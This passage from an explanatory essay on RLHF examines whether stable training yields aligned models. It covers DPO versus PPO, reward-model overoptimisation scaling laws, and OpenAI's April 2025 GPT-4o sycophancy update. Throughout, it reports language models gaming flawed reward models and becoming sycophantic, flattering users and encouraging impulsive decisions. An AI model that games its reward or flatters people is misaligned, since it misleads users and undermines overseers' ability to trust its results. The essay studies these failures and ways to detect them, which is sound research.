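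The drawback is that DPO never samples or scores the current policy's responses. Its loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so values of −1 and −6 give the same loss as 2 and −3. With −1 and −6, the preferred response has become about a third as likely as it was at the start, and the lost probability has gone to responses outside the dataset, which might be better or worse. PPO would sample and score some of them.

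To compare quality, Hu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each method and had GPT-4 judge each version's answers to 160 prompts against those of the fine-tuned starting model. PPO won 63.5% of the time and DPO 60.1%, each with a standard error of 3.8 points. The 3.4-point gap is smaller than its standard error, which is about 5.4 points if the two results are unrelated. PPO's answers were also 12% longer. The comparison doesn't show that either method is better, and confirming a gap this small would take around 3,000 prompts.

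More recent work suggests that the fixed dataset accounts for much of DPO's stability. The creative-writing policy that improved and then got much worse in Raychev and colleagues' 2026 experiments was trained with online DPO, which uses fresh samples. Training could therefore again reinforce responses that the judge mistakenly favored. By contrast, the weighted supervised fine-tuning in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, also from 2026, stayed steady.

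Offline DPO is therefore an attractive starting point for a team with a small budget and good comparison data. The case for RLHF is stronger when the policy needs to produce responses very different from those in the dataset and the reward model can still score those responses accurately.

### How much do laboratories waste?

Public figures show that companies spend far more compute on research than on final training runs, though they don't show how much of it instability wastes. Denain and Wu compared estimates for three companies:

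| Company | Research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released, and most of that isn't waste. Similarly, the 100,000-GPU-hour run by Khatri and colleagues was part of a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, and the other runs helped the team decide how to set up that run.

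The estimates are also uncertain. The research institute Epoch AI based its OpenAI figure on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. For MiniMax, a single video model accounts for about 40% of the estimated cost of final training, and leaving out that model's family cuts the share from 22.6% to 12.2%. All three figures cover pretraining as well as reinforcement learning, so they don't isolate the cost of RLHF.

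Denain and Wu say that failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs make research use hardware less efficiently, but they don't estimate how much each contributes. No laboratory seems to have published a count of its failed RLHF runs. Research papers can't supply that count because, as Verma points out, most of them report the runs that worked.

The waste is therefore unmeasured, even though budgets are growing quickly. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected research and development compute at about $9 billion for 2025, and later reported that the company had committed to about $50 billion of compute for all purposes in 2026. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion of its research compute on something other than final training runs. The public figures are consistent with unstable runs having wasted 1% of that ($45 million) or 20% ($900 million).

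## Can a stable run still produce a badly aligned model?

A stable run can still produce a badly aligned model, because training can move steadily towards the wrong objective. PPO and GRPO receive only a number for each response, which doesn't show whether a high score came from a good answer or a flaw in the reward model. If flattery scores higher than honesty, small, accurate updates will reinforce flattery as reliably as they would have reinforced honesty.

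Suppose a team accidentally swaps the labels in its comparisons, so the reward model learns to prefer the worse answer in every pair. The reward could climb steadily, with no spikes in entropy or KL divergence, while the answers got worse. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names reward hacking and unstable optimisation as separate concerns in RLHF, and recommends human judgements and safety tests even when the reward is high.

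Swapped labels are an extreme case. More often the reward model is roughly right, and training improves the model for a while before making it worse.

### How far can a policy go before quality falls?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when the harm begins. Asking people to judge responses throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then trained a policy with PPO to score well on a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's responses.

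The gold score first rose and then fell, following

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. A larger $\alpha$ means more improvement for a given distance, and a larger $\beta$ means the improvement runs out sooner. The slope of this curve is $\alpha-\beta\ln d-\beta$. Setting it to zero gives the distance at which true quality peaks:

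$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

At that distance the bracket in the first formula equals $\beta$, so the peak score is $\beta d^*$.

The table shows an illustrative case with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.3$. Gao and colleagues found no reliable formula for the proxy score, but it eventually grew roughly in proportion to $d$, so the table sets the measured reward equal to $d$.

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Measured reward | True reward |
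|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 25 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 10.3 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 400 | 20.0 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 784 | 28.0 | 0.0 |

At a distance of 28, the policy is no better than the starting model, although its measured reward is nearly three times as high as at the peak.

All of this can happen in a stable run. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence in these experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew at a steady rate. If $d$ rises by 1 every 100 steps, true quality peaks at about step 1,030 and has lost a third of its gain by step 2,000. The measured reward rises in a straight line throughout, so an engineer who watches only that reward would miss the decline.

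Stability can even make the damage worse, because a stable run can continue far past the peak in this example, while a run that collapses at step 900 never reaches it.

Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall by themselves. Suppose the measured reward is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. A response that scores 1 point higher is, on average, half a point better, so true quality rises more slowly than measured reward but doesn't fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those the reward model learned from, such as the 400-word answers in the earlier example about length.

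This also explains why a better reward model helped so much. Larger proxy reward models had a lower $\beta$, while $\alpha$ hardly changed. In the example, cutting $\beta$ from 0.30 to 0.25 moves the peak from a distance of 10 to a distance of 20 and raises it from 3.1 to 5.0.

The KL penalty did much less. It made the policy stop moving sooner, much like ending the run early, but at any given distance the gold score was the same with or without it. The proxy score was higher with the penalty, so this stabilising measure made the training curve look better without improving the responses. The team warns that the result may depend on the settings. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says instead that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given distance.

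The experiment probably understates the problem in one respect. The gold model's preferences were correct by definition, whereas human judges sometimes choose an answer that only looks right. A policy can exploit those mistakes too, even if the reward model copies the judges' preferences perfectly.

### What has changed since 2022?

The same formula also fits methods that don't use a reinforcement learning loop. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts instead of a gold reward model. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Overoptimisation still occurs with DPO, even though DPO removes several causes of instability, as explained in the previous section.

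Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues show the pattern in a recent model in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026). They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks, using a different preference reward model for each. In one, the model replied to patients as a counsellor, and the reward model had learned from psychologists' judgements. In the other, it wrote short stories. The algorithm had several of the usual safeguards. It clipped its updates, included a KL term, and discarded responses more than eight steps out of date.

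The reward rose steadily on both tasks, but the scores on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 for counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 for writing. Between the best checkpoint and the end of the counselling run, the score for communication problems specific to AI fell from 3.29 to 2.52, while the score for clinical accuracy and competence fell only from 3.66 to 3.54. A team that tested only the clinical content might have missed most of the decline.

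More preference data should delay the fall, though perhaps not by much. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to a prompt. The largest true gain was linear in $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

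Their theory also suggests that the KL budget, which is how far a policy can safely move, should grow with the logarithm of $M$, so doubling the data justifies adding only about 0.7 to it. That figure doesn't transfer directly to PPO, which uses far more KL divergence than picking the best of several responses does. Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policies, but they name doing so as a next step.

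Some faulty rewards do not produce a rise followed by a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that adds the same constant to every score is wrong about every response but still ranks them perfectly, so choosing the highest score does no harm. Harm depends on whether the errors favour particular kinds of response.

At the other extreme, quality can fall from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with GRPO and a reward almost uncorrelated with correctness. Between steps 15 and 45, the average reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of the run, accuracy on a larger set was 43 points lower than before training. The answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

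The KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007. Software for GRPO often reports this figure per token, so it may not be comparable with the distances in the 2022 study. Even so, a small KL divergence didn't mean the model was safe from a bad reward.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a faulty reward affecting a publicly released model is an update to GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT. The update, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

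OpenAI published two accounts within about a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company gave too much weight to short-term feedback and not enough to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together with other changes, including ones to memory and to how recent the data was, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

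This can happen even if nobody changes the main reward. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 2.0 and a flattering one 1.2, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 1.5. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, 1.70 to 1.26. If the weights are equal, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.35 to 1.25, but training would be just as smooth.

The update also did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and decided to rely on the evaluation and trial results. The trial was a particularly weak check because it partly used the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that had gone into the reward. A model that learns to please people in the moment should score well on both the reward and the trial.

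By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI does not blame unstable optimisation in either account. DeepLearning.AI's report on the episode, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, attributes it to lapses in quality control during alignment. The run may still have been unstable, since OpenAI's accounts include no training curves. But the changed rewards and missing tests are enough to explain what happened, and a more stable run would not have fixed either.

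### Do good performance and stable training go together?

In the 2022 study and the counselling experiment, training went smoothly but the results were bad. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the January 2026 experiment with a simulated running robot described earlier, report that fragile training can also produce good results. In thousands of experiments with simulated robots and small GPT-2 models learning to predict text, they deliberately disturbed training partway through and watched whether it recovered.

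The team disturbed training by multiplying the learning rate by ten for ten steps, adding noise to the weights, corrupting some of the input, or reversing the sign of some of the gradients. They counted a run as collapsed if its performance dropped more than two standard deviations below its earlier level and stayed there for 100 steps. They also measured how well the gradients from different batches agreed, and trained a separate model to summarise several such signals and detect departures from normal training.

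The paper's main finding is that performance often does not predict stability. In the robot experiment, PPO's score before the jump in learning rate did not indicate that it would collapse. The evidence for language models is weaker. For large models, the paper relies on published reports of trouble in training GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA. These reports show that successful models can have difficult runs, but not that better models are more fragile.

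In the GPT-2 experiments, the gradients stopped agreeing soon after each kind of disturbance, but the resulting spike varied greatly. The paper's measure of it was 5 for the higher learning rate and 219 for the reversed gradients. In runs that collapsed, the summary signal also moved away from normal before performance fell. The team found this in finished runs and doesn't claim that the signal can predict a collapse.

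The study didn't test RLHF, and it couldn't have revealed a misaligned model. In both the robot and text-prediction tasks, the training objective was the actual goal, so a higher score always meant a better result. The study supports measuring stability separately, but the evidence that a stable run can produce a misaligned model comes from the experiments with imperfect rewards.

### Can stabilising measures hide a problem?

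Some measures that stabilize a run also remove evidence that the reward is flawed. Clipping the rewards, for example, removes a long tail of extreme scores like the one that accompanied pattern collapse in the Fudan team's PPO run. A team that logs only the clipped values would miss this warning sign, but logging the raw scores too takes almost no extra work.

GRPO's normalisation has a similar weakness. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) argues that it treats every score in a group as equally reliable. If the reward model scores one answer 3.0 with high uncertainty and another 2.0 with low uncertainty, GRPO pushes the policy towards the first. The update is a reasonable size, so nothing looks wrong, but the policy may be learning to favour the answers whose scores are least reliable.

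A reward curve can also look healthy again after training has gone badly wrong. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to reason about which of two research ideas would do better, using a checkable reward for the right answer in the right format. Near step 24,000, the responses suddenly became very long and the reward dropped. Then the responses shrank to nine tokens and the reward recovered. The model had stopped reasoning and was giving only the answer, but the reward curve showed only a temporary drop.

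Responses can also become less varied during a smooth run. By the end of the story-writing run that used only the reward model, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In the counselling run, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none. Baldo and colleagues point out that one such reply is harmless. The reward model scores each reply separately, so the score doesn't account for the policy giving thousands of other people the same opening.

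Entropy might not reveal this either, because a policy can vary its sentences widely even if they are all about galactic empires. Engineers have to compare responses to different prompts to notice the narrowing.

It's less clear that stabilising measures cause the narrowing. The story-writing experiment didn't vary them, and the reward model's scoring is enough to explain the result. A KL penalty should help preserve variety if the starting model's responses are varied. Zhang and colleagues also found that some randomness, such as a policy that keeps trying different actions, tended to protect training from collapse. Lowering the sampling temperature may reduce the range of responses the policy tries, as in Nvidia's coding experiments, but a team can stabilise training in other ways.

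### Does a stable run make a bad reward easier to trace?

Stable training still arguably helps with alignment indirectly, by making a bad model easier to diagnose. When an unstable run produces a bad model, the cause could be the reward, the value model, out-of-date samples or a software mismatch. If the run was stable, most of these causes are less likely, and the team can concentrate on the reward.

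If a model is badly aligned, smooth training curves make it more likely that the reward was at fault. Suppose half of all bad models come from faulty rewards and half from faulty optimisation, and that training curves look smooth in 90% of the first group and 20% of the second. Then about 82% of the bad models with smooth curves have a faulty reward. These percentages are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever faulty optimisation is more likely than a faulty reward to make the curves visibly unstable.

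Zhang and colleagues' results give this some indirect support. Very different disturbances caused a loss of agreement between gradients in nearly the same way, so an engineer couldn't identify the problem from that loss alone. If RLHF behaves similarly, the cause of an unstable run should be hard to identify from its training curves. But the size of the later spike differed between disturbances, so the curves still provide some information.

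Baldo and colleagues provide the best evidence that a team can detect a bad reward during a stable run. Every five steps, a separate language model read 32 recent responses with their scores and looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. When it found one, it wrote a penalty for it, and a smaller model checked every new response for that habit. Each match lowered the response's score by 0.5 points. The counselling run produced 20 penalties.

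| Benchmark score | Reward model only: best / final | With penalties: best / final |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69 / 3.37 | 3.92 / 3.80 |
| Story writing | 58.9 / 54.8 | 62.1 / 60.5 |

Both versions used the same algorithm, so the improvement shows that much of the damage came from the reward. At the end of training, over 90% of replies from the counselling model trained without penalties showed at least one of the bad habits.

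But this evidence supports reading the responses more than it supports keeping training stable. None of the 20 habits showed up in the reward curve. The team also didn't try the method on an unstable run, where it might have worked just as well, since a reader can spot a repeated opening even when the gradients are noisy. Retraining the reward model on the habits they had found didn't fully fix the problem either, because the policy still learned to exploit the retrained model.

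Instability can also point to a bad reward. Nvidia's RLHF runs became unstable with a small reward model but stayed stable with a much larger one. In the Tencent experiment, uneven reward scores caused both a poor run and most of the forgetting. Smoothing the updates alone might have given those teams longer runs and less reason to examine the reward.

Even when nobody suspects the optimisation, the exact cause can be difficult to find. In its second account, OpenAI says only that each of several changes "may have played a part" in the sycophancy. The changes had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, and the problem appeared after it combined them. According to Lambert's textbook, researchers also don't yet know how much of the harm from overoptimisation in RLHF comes from reward models that can't represent people's preferences, from too little data, or from errors in training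 the policy.

Stability across seeds may help more here than a smooth training curve. To find out which of three changes made a model sycophantic, a team could train one version with all three changes and three versions that each leave one out. By the earlier formula, if a change shifts the sycophancy score by twice the standard deviation between seeds, each version needs about 4 runs, or 16 in total. If the shift only equals the standard deviation, the total is about 64. A team that already has a test for sycophancy would therefore need far fewer runs to identify the faulty part of a reward if its training recipe varies little between seeds.
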